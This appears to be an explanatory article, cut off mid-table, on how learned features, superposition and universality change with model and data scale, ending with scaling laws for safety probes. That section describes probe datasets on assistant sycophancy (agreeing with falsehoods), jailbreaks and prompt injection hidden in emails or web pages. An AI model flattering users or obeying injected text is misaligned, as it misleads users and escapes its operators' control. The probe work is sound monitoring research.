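# How learned representations and features change with model size and training data

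## What is measured when representations are said to scale

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence, through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes in. A scaling law is a formula that relates a measured quantity to the size of a network or the amount of data it was trained on. The best-known scaling laws for language models describe the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. More recently, researchers have fitted the same kind of formula to measurements of the activations, such as how easily a simple classifier can read a property out of them or how closely two models' activations resemble each other.

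Much of the interest in how representations scale is practical, because researchers can take a small model apart in detail, but the models people use are far larger. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argues that if different models learn similar internals, findings from small models will carry over to large ones, and if they don't, the field should turn to automated tools that interpret the large models directly. A scaling law for internals is relevant to that choice, but its implications depend a good deal on what it measures.

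### Representations, features and superposition

A representation is the vector of activations that a network produces for an input at a given layer. In Pythia-70m, an open language model with about 70 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), this vector has 512 entries. In Gemma-2-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters, it has 3,584. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "this text is in French" or "this statement is true". Researchers often model a feature as a direction in activation space, which has one axis per entry of the vector, and measure the feature's strength by how far the input's vector extends in that direction.

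*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets a stricter condition with two requirements. A feature's activation must predict the concept, and changing that activation must change the model's behaviour in the matching way. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict one labelled property from activations, tests only the first requirement.

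The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and distinguishes a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples contradict the strong version, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defender can respond to any counterexample by saying that the hypothesis never covered that feature.

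Lee and colleagues want every claim of linearity to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset. A network trained on records of the board game Othello shows why. Probes of its activations distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99 per cent accuracy. A researcher who tested only for colour would have concluded that the network did not represent the board in a cleanly linear way.

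The word "linear" also refers to more than one property. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three: a probe can read the concept, adding a direction to the activations can steer the output, and the whole representation is a sum of such directions. A successful probe does not establish the other two.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that partly overlap. If every feature needed its own axis, Pythia-70m could hold at most 512 of them at a layer. High-dimensional spaces leave a lot of room for superposition, because two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 in 512 dimensions and about 0.017 in 3,584 dimensions, where zero would mean no overlap. As a result, a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features, so researchers look for features with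 tools such as the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even where features do not outnumber neurons, and dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

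### Universality

Universality is the claim that separately trained models learn the same features (the strong form) or features that are similar up to a simple map, such as a rotation of the whole activation space (the weak form). *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version close to the weak form, in which individual features may differ between two models but the spaces they span match when rotation is ignored.

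Researchers use the terms "weak" and "strong" differently. Barez and colleagues use "weak" for convergence on the same algorithms and "strong" for convergence of the representations themselves. For Chughtai and colleagues, "weak" means that models share underlying principles but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) criticizes the literature for rarely specifying which level is meant, and the criticism seems fair.

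Even tiny networks can learn the same algorithm but different features. Chughtai and colleagues found this on a task simple enough for them to check both. They trained small networks to combine the elements of finite groups, for instance to work out the result of shuffling five objects one way and then another, and reverse-engineered what the networks had learned. The networks consistently used one general algorithm, which can run on any of several mathematical building blocks. The network they studied most closely, trained on shuffles of five objects, used two of the six non-trivial blocks they tracked. Which blocks a network learned, how many, and in what order varied with the random starting point.

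### Readability, arrangement and recurrence

Much of the confusion about scaling inside networks comes from conflating three questions. The first is whether a piece of information is present in the activations and can be extracted by a simple method. The second is whether two models arrange the same inputs in the same way, so that inputs close together in one are close together in the other. The third is whether the same individual features appear in another model, or when training is repeated.

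An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Three models each represent a statement with two numbers.

| Statement | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Paris is in Peru (false) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| 2 + 2 = 4 (true) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 + 2 = 5 (false) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |

A linear probe distinguishes true from false perfectly in all three models, so they score equally on readability. The probe uses the first number in model A, the second in model B, and the sum of the two in model C.

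Models A and B encode truth along perpendicular directions, so a probe built for A classifies only two of four statements correctly on B, which is chance level. B's representations are A's rotated by 90 degrees, so the distances between statements are the same in both models, and a single rotation makes A's probe work on B. This pair satisfies weak universality but not strong universality, if the strong form requires the same directions.

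Model C has one feature for truth about geography and another for truth about arithmetic, but neither represents truth in general. In A, "Paris is in France" lies closer to "Paris is in Peru" than to "2 + 2 = 5", while in C it lies closer to "2 + 2 = 5". No rotation or stretching of the plane turns A into C, so the features do not recur even up to a simple map, although truth is linearly readable in both models.

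Something like the relation between A and B occurs in real models. Separately trained models have no common set of axes, and *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) points out that an equation between a direction in one and a direction in another is undefined without a map between them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starts. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess at their average would have, but a single fitted rotation brought the reconstruction almost back to the level the SAE reached on its own copy. This is a preprint by one independent researcher on a very small model, so it is weak evidence about large ones. *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, however, found a shared low-dimensional core and a remainder particular to each model for the behaviours it studied, which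 would put real pairs somewhere between the A and B relation and the A and C relation.

### Five quantities that go by the name of scale

"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters in the subject model (the model under study) or the number of training tokens (the pieces of text it learned from), and changing either one changes the network. It can also refer to the number of labelled examples used to train a probe, the dictionary size of an SAE, or the number of inputs used to test or compare representations. Changing any of these three affects only the measuring instrument or the sample, not the network.

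A curve that improves with more probe labels shows how quickly a probe learns from a fixed model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) separately varies model size, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the number of labels, from 32 to a million, while holding each dataset's test set at the same 36,000 examples. Even then, a larger model usually has a longer activation vector, which gives the probe more input values.

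Researchers can choose an SAE's dictionary size freely, though it is easy to confuse with model size. Lan and colleagues used 32,768 latents (dictionary entries, each a candidate feature) for Pythia-70m and 16,384 for Gemma-2-9B, which has well over a hundred times as many parameters. Simply counting latents would have made the smaller model appear to have more features.

Some similarity scores depend on the number of test inputs, although adding inputs usually just reduces noise. One example is the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Two unrelated models will share about 10 per cent of these neighbours by chance among 100 inputs, and about 0.1 per cent among 10,000.

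### Power laws, floors and forecasts

The template for measuring how representations scale comes from work on the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computing power, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A power law has the form y = A·N^(−α), where N is the scale, A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast y falls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives Kaplan's exponents as about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, so doubling either lowers the loss by only 5 or 6 per cent.

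Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. It should correspond to the entropy of text, the unpredictability that even an ideal model could not remove. Kaplan's team had advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to make models larger. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. A developer who follows this advice increases both at once, so comparing the resulting models cannot show which of the two changed the representations.

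Taking logarithms of a power law gives log y = log A − α·log N, which is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. A researcher can estimate A and α by fitting a line to the logged measurements. If y has a floor, the measurements curve away from the line as they approach the floor, and only the excess above the floor still plots as a straight line.

The bend can be hard to see. Suppose an error inside a family of models follows 0.10 + 0.20/√N, where N is the number of parameters in billions. A researcher measures it at 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters and fits a straight line with no floor.

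| Model size | 1B | 4B | 16B | 64B (held out) | 256B (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| Straight-line fit | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.147 | 0.104 | 0.074 |

The fit gives an exponent of 0.25 when the true one is 0.5, and by 256 billion parameters it predicts an error well below the floor. Yet it is within about 0.008 of all three measured points and explains 99 per cent of the variation in the logarithms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a wrong floor can distort the estimate of the exponent in this way.

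Adding a floor to the formula doesn't settle the matter, because a formula with three constants can fit these three points exactly, leaving no error to inspect. The estimated constants are also sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the measurement at 16 billion were 0.155 instead of 0.150, the estimated floor would rise from 0.10 to about 0.118, and if it were 0.145, the floor would drop to about 0.078. The first real test is to compare the formula's prediction with the measurement from a fourth model that was left out of the fit.

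Curves that fit measured losses about equally well can give very different predictions at larger scales. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built a synthetic dataset on which two curves, both within 1 per cent of the best possible fit, differed by a factor of about 75 in their predictions of the computing power needed to reach a given loss far beyond the data. On four real datasets, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's curve differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the procedure had failed to find the best fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) repeated the fitting on separate samples of 128 small training runs each. The curves agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the loss floor varied greatly.

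Forecasts can still be accurate. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, a law fitted to low-compute runs predicted the loss of five later models to within 1 per cent, at up to 113 times the largest compute budget in the fit. The fit used 136 combinations of budget and model size. On Hoffmann's own data, however, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the full set well but predicts held-out larger runs less accurately the further their compute exceeds that of the fitted runs. Some trends also don't have the assumed shape. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) describes cases where performance gets worse before it improves, which a single power law with a floor cannot reproduce whatever its constants.

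Scaling laws for model internals can be based on much less evidence than this, because a family of released models has only a few sizes. Wu and Wei had seven sizes in their largest family and two in their smallest, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Their better evidence comes from fitting the smaller models in a family and recording a prediction for each larger one before measuring it.

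## What theory predicts, and tests on networks of different widths

A fitted curve can forecast how much a measurement will change in a larger model, but not which features that model will have. Theories of why the loss falls with scale do make predictions about features, and two of them disagree. In the quantization model, a small network has only the most common features, and a larger network adds rarer ones. In the superposition account, small and large networks have the same features, and extra width reduces the interference between them. Experiments that change a network's width and little else partly test both theories.

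### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the knowledge a network needs comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill such as continuing a numbered list. A network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first. Usefulness follows a power law, so the k-th most common quantum helps with a share of predictions p_k proportional to k^−(1+α).

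The loss law follows from adding up the quanta a network lacks. Suppose each prediction depends on one quantum, and costs b on average if the network lacks that quantum and a if the network has it. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has the loss

L_n = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The sum in brackets is the tail of the frequency distribution. Replacing it with an integral of k^−(1+α) from n to infinity gives a quantity proportional to n^−α, so the loss falls towards its floor, a, as a power law in n with exponent α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss falls with the same exponent in N.

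When the exponent is small, most of the remaining loss comes from a very long tail of rare quanta. At α = 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues measured on the Pythia models, a network needs about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve the gap between its loss and the floor.

The model predicts that a smaller network's features are nested within a larger network's. A network with 2,000 quanta would have all the quanta of a network with 1,000, plus another 1,000 that are less common. A catalogue of the small network's features would therefore remain correct for the large one, but it would lack the rarer features.

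The theory predicts the order of common quanta much more firmly than the order of rare ones. With the same α, a network uses the most common quantum 2.1 times as often as the second, but the 1,000th only 0.1 per cent more often than the 1,001st. Chance differences between training runs could easily swap the order of two quanta this rare. Two networks of the same size could therefore share their common features and differ in their rarest ones without seriously contradicting the theory.

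Michaud and colleagues first tried the theory on a dataset built to satisfy its assumptions. In each of its 500 subtasks, a network must determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contain an odd number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. Networks with one hidden layer learned each subtask abruptly, in rough order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly because it combined hundreds of separate drops. Larger networks learned more subtasks. The curve for network size was noisier than the curve for data, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that the random starting weights may influence which subtasks a network learns.

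The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues found that mean loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 across the first six Pythia models, but they left out the seventh and largest because it did not fit the trend. The loss on a few individual tokens fell suddenly at one model size, while the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The theory explains this by saying that predicting most tokens depends on several quanta. But loss would also fall gradually if there were no discrete quanta, and Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

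They also searched for quanta inside the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and grouped those whose loss depended on the weights in similar ways. If each group corresponds to a quantum, group size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.083 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −1.24, and they estimated its uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the artificial dataset, where the correct slope was −1.4, the same procedure gave about −1.1.

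This match only weakly supports the theory, partly because the expected slope is uncertain. The figure of 0.083 comes from treating the whole mean loss as a power law, while the theory's power law applies only to the loss above the floor. The *Chinchilla Scaling* replication, whose formula includes a floor, has a parameter exponent of about 0.35, which would imply a slope of −1.35. The measured slope is compatible with both slopes. More importantly, the groups all came from one model, so the experiment did not test whether larger models keep the features of smaller ones. Michaud and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that scaling changes what networks learn altogether.

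The theory also predicts how fast the loss falls with data. Suppose a network learns a quantum only after seeing τ examples that use it. With D training examples, the last quantum it learns satisfies D·p_n = τ, so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the loss falls with an exponent of α/(1+α) in D. The exponent for data should therefore be smaller than the one for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite, with 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. Given that parameter exponent, the theory would predict about 0.071 for data. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from a range of studies and judged them too messy to settle the matter. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model is accurate for parameters but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

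Frequency may not be the only thing that determines the order of learning. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews rival accounts in which some skills depend on others. It cites work that examined language models partway through training and found that component tasks appeared before the composite tasks that need them. Dependencies would change the order of learning but not necessarily the nesting, because a larger network would still need the components.

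Features can also form before the behaviour that uses them. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually learned internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. If something similar happens across model sizes, a small model that fails at a task may already have some of the features a larger model uses to succeed. In that case, a jump in performance is poor evidence that the larger model's features are new.

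*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) applies similar reasoning to sparse autoencoders. On this reasoning, a sparse autoencoder would use its latents for the most frequent features first.

### Why width reduces interference

The quantization model leaves out superposition, which is central to Liu, Liu and Gore's *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). They trained small networks to compress n features into m dimensions, where m is much smaller than n, and then reconstruct the features. Each feature had its own frequency and learned direction. They controlled how many features a network stored by changing a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights.

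In networks with weak superposition, the m most common features get roughly one dimension each and the rest are not represented. The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the unrepresented features. This is the same tail sum as in the quantization model, so the loss follows a power law, m^−α, only if the feature frequencies also follow a power law.

With strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the error comes from overlap between directions. Suppose an input contains only feature j. When the network reads out feature i, it picks up a false signal proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions, so the squared error is proportional to the square of that cosine.

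Geometry explains why the squared cosine shrinks with width. Take a direction of length 1 in a space with m perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of its cosines with those axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. Its expected squared cosine with a randomly chosen direction is also 1/m. When there are far more features than dimensions, even a careful arrangement leaves at least one pair with a squared cosine of about 1/m or more.

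If overlap is the main source of error, doubling the width halves the error, whatever the frequencies of the features.

At most m(m+1)/2 directions, or roughly m²/2, can be arranged so that all pairs overlap equally little. In the trained networks, roughly the m²/2 most common features had small overlaps, and the rarer features were crowded together. If frequencies fall steeply enough, the crowded features dominate the error. Liu and colleagues found that the error fell with width with an exponent of approximately the larger of 1 and 2α, a rule they observed but did not derive rigorously. In networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, the fitted exponent was 1.01 when frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they fell as a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly.

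On this account, a feature found only in the larger of two models may also be in the smaller one, but with so much interference that a probe or an SAE misses it. Frequency still matters, because a wider layer has room for more well-separated directions and the common features occupy them first. By the m²/2 estimate, a layer as wide as Pythia-70m's has room for about 131,000 such directions, and one as wide as Gemma-2-9B's has room for about 6.4 million. Both theories therefore predict that common features will be the most stable across sizes, but they differ on whether a small model lacks the rare features or stores them with heavy interference.

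Rotating all the directions together leaves every overlap unchanged, so the theory is compatible with weak universality but gives no reason to expect strong universality.

Liu and colleagues tested the account on four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with up to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the matching row of the final matrix, which turns activations into next-token predictions, as its direction. Every token had a clearly non-zero direction even though there were far more tokens than dimensions, so the models were in strong superposition in this sense. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, but the points were noisy and the team did not fit a line to them.

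They then measured each model's loss on four text datasets. With a separate floor for each combination of model family and dataset, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in width. For Hoffmann's models, they combined the published exponent in parameters with the relation between parameters and width, and inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 in width.

The loss result favours strong superposition over weak. Token frequency falls roughly in proportion to 1/rank, which corresponds to α near 0, where weak superposition would predict almost no power-law decline in loss. But these models also get deeper as they get wider, so the improvement can't be attributed to width alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in the transformer layers must contribute to the loss, and argue that this part of the loss probably falls at a similar rate.

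Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlap result shows that token directions are spread out about as well as random ones, but not that training arranged them to reduce interference. Tokens are also an easy case for stability, since models with the same vocabulary have the same tokens regardless of size. The test doesn't show whether more abstract features, such as those in the middle layers, persist as models grow.

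### Can superposition and universality both hold?

Michaud and colleagues measure a network's capacity in parameters, while accounts of superposition measure it in dimensions. These two quantities can change in opposite directions. Katta (2024) uses this mismatch in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* to argue that two popular claims cannot both be true: that superposition within each layer is a complete theory of how networks represent features, and that two models trained on the same data to the same performance learn identical features.

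The argument starts from Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a transformer's loss depends mostly on its number of parameters and only weakly on its shape. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width. If the number of layers is halved, the width must grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, to keep the parameter count the same. The total number of neurons (layers times width) then falls to about 0.71 of its original value.

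Two hypothetical models illustrate the consequence, assuming both learn the same one million features and divide them evenly among their layers.

| | Original | Half the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 12 |
| Width | 1,024 | 1,448 |
| Layers × width² | 25.2 million | 25.2 million |
| Total neurons | 24,576 | 17,376 |
| Features per layer | 41,667 | 83,333 |
| Features per neuron | 41 | 58 |

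The shallower model has to fit about 1.41 times as many features into each neuron. Katta's own example is more extreme. It has twice the width and a quarter of the layers, which halves the number of neurons and doubles the features per neuron.

Katta then applies a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering many quantities from few measurements. To recover n features from m neurons, when each feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, m must be at least on the order of n·p·log(1/p). The maximum number of features per neuron is therefore on the order of 1/(p·log(1/p)), which depends only on p, so tighter packing requires rarer features. But how often a feature occurs depends on the data, which is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either the two models' features differ or superposition is only part of the explanation.

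Kaplan's finding about shape is probably the best supported of the premises. Katta notes that the ratio of width to layers could vary more than tenfold with little effect on performance, and the example in the table changes it by a factor of only 2.8.

Katta's calculation looks weakest where it divides the features among layers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a vector passed to the next layer, so a feature that one layer adds can remain available in many later ones. At the other extreme, if all million features were present at every layer, the original model would have 977 features per dimension and the shallower one 691, so the shallower model would be less crowded. The direction of the effect therefore depends on how long features persist from layer to layer, which the calculation leaves out.

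The argument also assumes that the original model has as many features as its neurons can hold. The compressed-sensing result only sets a minimum number of neurons, and a model may have more. If each feature is active on one input in a thousand, and the unknown constant in the formula is 1, a layer can hold up to about 145 features per neuron. Both 41 and 58 features per neuron are well below that limit. The shallower model would have somewhat more interference, but its features could be the same.

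Katta suggests that the conflict would disappear if a layer's capacity grew with the square of its width, but thinks this would need a completely new compression scheme. The m²/2 estimate from Liu and colleagues seems to allow such growth within ordinary superposition. By that estimate, both models in the table have room for about 12.6 million nearly perpendicular directions across all their layers. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the estimate is based on pairs of directions, and interference adds up when many features are active at once. A layer that holds twice as many features will usually have about twice as many active at a time, but will be only 1.41 times as wide.

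It is also doubtful that equal performance implies identical features. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on group operations solved the same task with different features, and two language models can reach the same average loss by doing well on different texts. Katta's argument therefore doesn't show that superposition is incompatible with the weak form of universality. But it does give a reason not to expect the same features in each layer of two models that match in size and loss but have different shapes.

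### Experiments that change only the width

Larger models in a released family are usually both wider and deeper, so researchers isolate the effect of width by training their own networks, mostly small ones. Much of this work predates the current interest in SAE features and compares whole representations.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset, scaling every layer to between a quarter and seven times its standard width. At each width they trained five networks from different random starts and measured how similar they were. Their measure finds the combinations of neurons in one network that correlate best with combinations in another, and gives more weight to those that account for more of the activity. It treats networks that differ only by an invertible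 linear map as the same, so it tests for something close to weak universality.

The wider networks were more alike, but they were also more accurate. The correlation between a group's test accuracy and the distance between its members was −0.96, so the experiment can't separate the effect of width from the effect of learning the task better. In the same work, networks trained on the true labels became more alike in their later layers than networks that had to memorize random labels, which suggests that the task is important.

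When Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical shape with different learning rates (the size of the weight changes at each training step), the networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate. Comparing widths can therefore mislead if the learning rate suits one width better than another.

*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), another early paper, reports that the activations of wide networks contained interpretable information about the inputs that seemed to be missing from those of narrow networks with the same test accuracy. If so, two models that perform equally well may still have different features, which is a further difficulty for Katta's premise.

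*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) suggests that larger networks do not always converge on the same representations. In networks with high capacity relative to the size of their training set, many consecutive layers had nearly the same representation, because they preserved and passed on a single dominant direction of variation. This "block structure" was unique to each trained model, but representations outside it were often similar across networks of different widths and depths. Wide and deep networks with similar overall accuracy also made different kinds of errors. Extra capacity may therefore make networks more alike when the task uses it, but allow them to differ when there is too little data.

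More recent experiments deal with the learning-rate problem by adjusting the initial weights and learning rates to the network's width. Under some ways of setting these, a network's internal features move less during training as it gets wider, and at infinite width they don't move at all. We would learn little about learned features by comparing such networks. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, scales the settings so that features keep learning at any width. *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* (2025) explains that under μP, both the activations and the change each training step makes to them keep a constant order of magnitude as the width grows.

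In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and transformer language models of many widths under μP, mostly without repeating data. Beyond a certain width, which depended on the task, the networks had nearly identical loss curves and gave nearly the same outputs on individual test inputs.

| Training data | Approximate width needed for consistent loss curves |
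|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images), one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs), four passes | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (text), one pass | 4,000 |

Vyas and colleagues found that the networks' internal representations converged too. They compared kernels, which are tables of how similar a layer's representations are for each pair of inputs. As width increased, the kernels approached those of the widest network, and so did the transformers' attention patterns.

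This is good evidence that networks of different widths arrange their inputs in the same way, but not that they have the same individual neurons. In the theory behind these experiments, the neurons in a wide layer behave like independent random draws from one distribution. A wider layer contains more draws, so a given neuron in a narrow network needn't have an exact counterpart in a wide one, even when the two layers have nearly the same kernel. The experiments did not look for features represented as directions.

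*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) cites this result, together with 2024 work by Noci and colleagues, as evidence that the infinite-width limit under μP closely tracks finite networks over long periods of training.

On ImageNet and on text, however, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind, the narrowest first. Part of the gap came from random variation in the networks' starting weights, which Vyas and colleagues could remove by averaging the outputs of several networks. But an averaged group of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so narrowness also causes a systematic error. Their analysis of the image classifiers suggests one reason. Narrow and wide networks had a similar range of quickly and slowly learned patterns, but more of the task depended on the slowly learned ones in the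 narrow networks.

Repeated data made the differences larger. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes over 200,000 images, the gaps in training loss did not close even at the greatest widths they could try. When they added noise to half the labels in a smaller dataset, some averaged ensembles of narrow networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones.

Both theories of features are consistent with early agreement followed by a growing gap. In the quantization model, all the networks learn the common skills first, and the narrow ones then run out of capacity. In the superposition account, interference limits the narrow networks once they have learned everything else they can. The way the loss depended on width is harder to reconcile with the superposition account. Late in training, power laws with a floor fitted the losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 very well, but their exponents differed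 between the tasks and clearly differed from 1. Liu and colleagues found an exponent near 1 in families where depth grew as well, so their agreement with the account may be partly due to depth. A single pass over Wikitext-103 may also be too little training for interference to dominate the loss.

Vyas and colleagues held training time fixed as they changed the width, and they caution that their conclusion applies only to that case. Developers who follow Hoffmann's advice train larger models on more data. Since the width needed for agreement rises with training time, small and large models trained this way may differ more than the experiments suggest.

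## Probe experiments on how readable information becomes

Probe experiments measure how readable a labelled property is in each model's activations, but they can't distinguish a small model that lacks a rare feature from one that stores it with heavy interference. Wu and Wei made enough of these measurements to fit scaling laws to them. They say no earlier probe study had varied model size, model family, task, number of labels and type of probe together.

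### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the subject model and records an activation vector h for each one, at a chosen layer and token. The probe computes a score, w·h + b, where w is a direction in activation space, with one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual training method, converts the score into a probability and adjusts w and b to match the training labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. A mass-mean probe uses a simpler method, setting w to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones.

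The researcher then scores new examples. Suppose two positive examples score 3 and 1, and two negative examples score 2 and 0. The positive example has the higher score in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75 and the probe error is 0.25. Random scores would give an error of about 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling an example positive, which makes it convenient for comparing models. But a deployed monitor needs a threshold and may have to produce very few false alarms, so a low probe error doesn't guarantee a useful monitor.

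### Six datasets of matched pairs

Existing safety datasets were mostly too easy for this purpose. Wu and Wei tested 14 public ones with a classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a text, and it reached an AUROC of at least 0.70 on all of them. On seven, a probe of Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 or more with only 32 labels, which left little room to observe improvement.

The six datasets therefore consist of minimal pairs, two examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. In the truth dataset, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version replaces the army with the Marine Corps. In the sycophancy dataset, a user makes such claims and the assistant agrees with both versions, so the probe has to detect agreement with a falsehood. Each policy-violation pair shows the same content with two different rules, and the content breaks only one of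 them.

The remaining datasets concern harmful requests. A pair in the general-harm dataset might contain one request for instructions on printing passable twenty-pound notes and another for instructions on printing passable stage money. The jailbreak dataset puts largely the same requests inside text meant to make a model comply, and the prompt-injection dataset puts them inside data that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

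Some shortcuts remain. For example, one relation in the truth test set is a person's given name, which can be easy to guess from the full name, as with "Gen'ichi" for Genichi Kawakami. A classifier given single statements reached an AUROC of 0.85 on that relation. In the general-harm dataset, an automated check flagged the labels of about 5 per cent of the pairs as questionable, but Wu and Wei kept those pairs.

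Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on each of 20 base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been further trained as assistants. Seven are Qwen2.5 models, and the rest come from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 families. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer at the final token. The CC++ probe, which Cunningham and colleagues designed for monitoring deployed models, uses the activations from every layer at every token and scores each example by its highest smoothed token score. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the CC++ probe has 100,352.

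### The two laws

With a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe on truth judgement fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. The size law describes this decline:

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, α is 0.22, and A, the predicted error at one billion parameters, is 0.15. Doubling the model size multiplies the error by 0.86, and halving the error takes a model about 25 times as large. The errors of all seven models are within 0.012 of the curve.

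Wu and Wei call E(N) a floor because more labels don't reduce the error below it. A second law describes how the error approaches that floor as the number of labels, D, increases:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D·√N)

The term 0.5 − E(N) is the gap between chance and the floor, and the fraction after it is the share of that gap that remains. With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. The fraction falls to one half when D equals B/√N and approaches zero as D grows. B is 3,400 on this task.

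With 1,000 labels, the predicted error is about 0.32 for the 7B model and about 0.185 for the 72B model. The 7B model's floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or about 0.098. The square root of 7 is about 2.65, so the remaining fraction is 3,400/(3,400 + 2,650), or 0.56, and the predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.56. For the 72B model, the floor is about 0.059 and the remaining fraction is 0.286. The floors differ by only 0.04, so most of the larger model's advantage at this budget comes from needing fewer labels.

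The next table gives the law's predictions for all seven models. The last column comes from fitting each model's learning curve separately.

| Qwen2.5 model | Predicted floor | Predicted error with 1,000 labels | Labels to cover half the distance, by the law | Labels to cover half the distance, fitted separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.17 | 0.44 | 4,900 | 8,180 |
| 1.5B | 0.13 | 0.40 | 2,760 | 2,040 |
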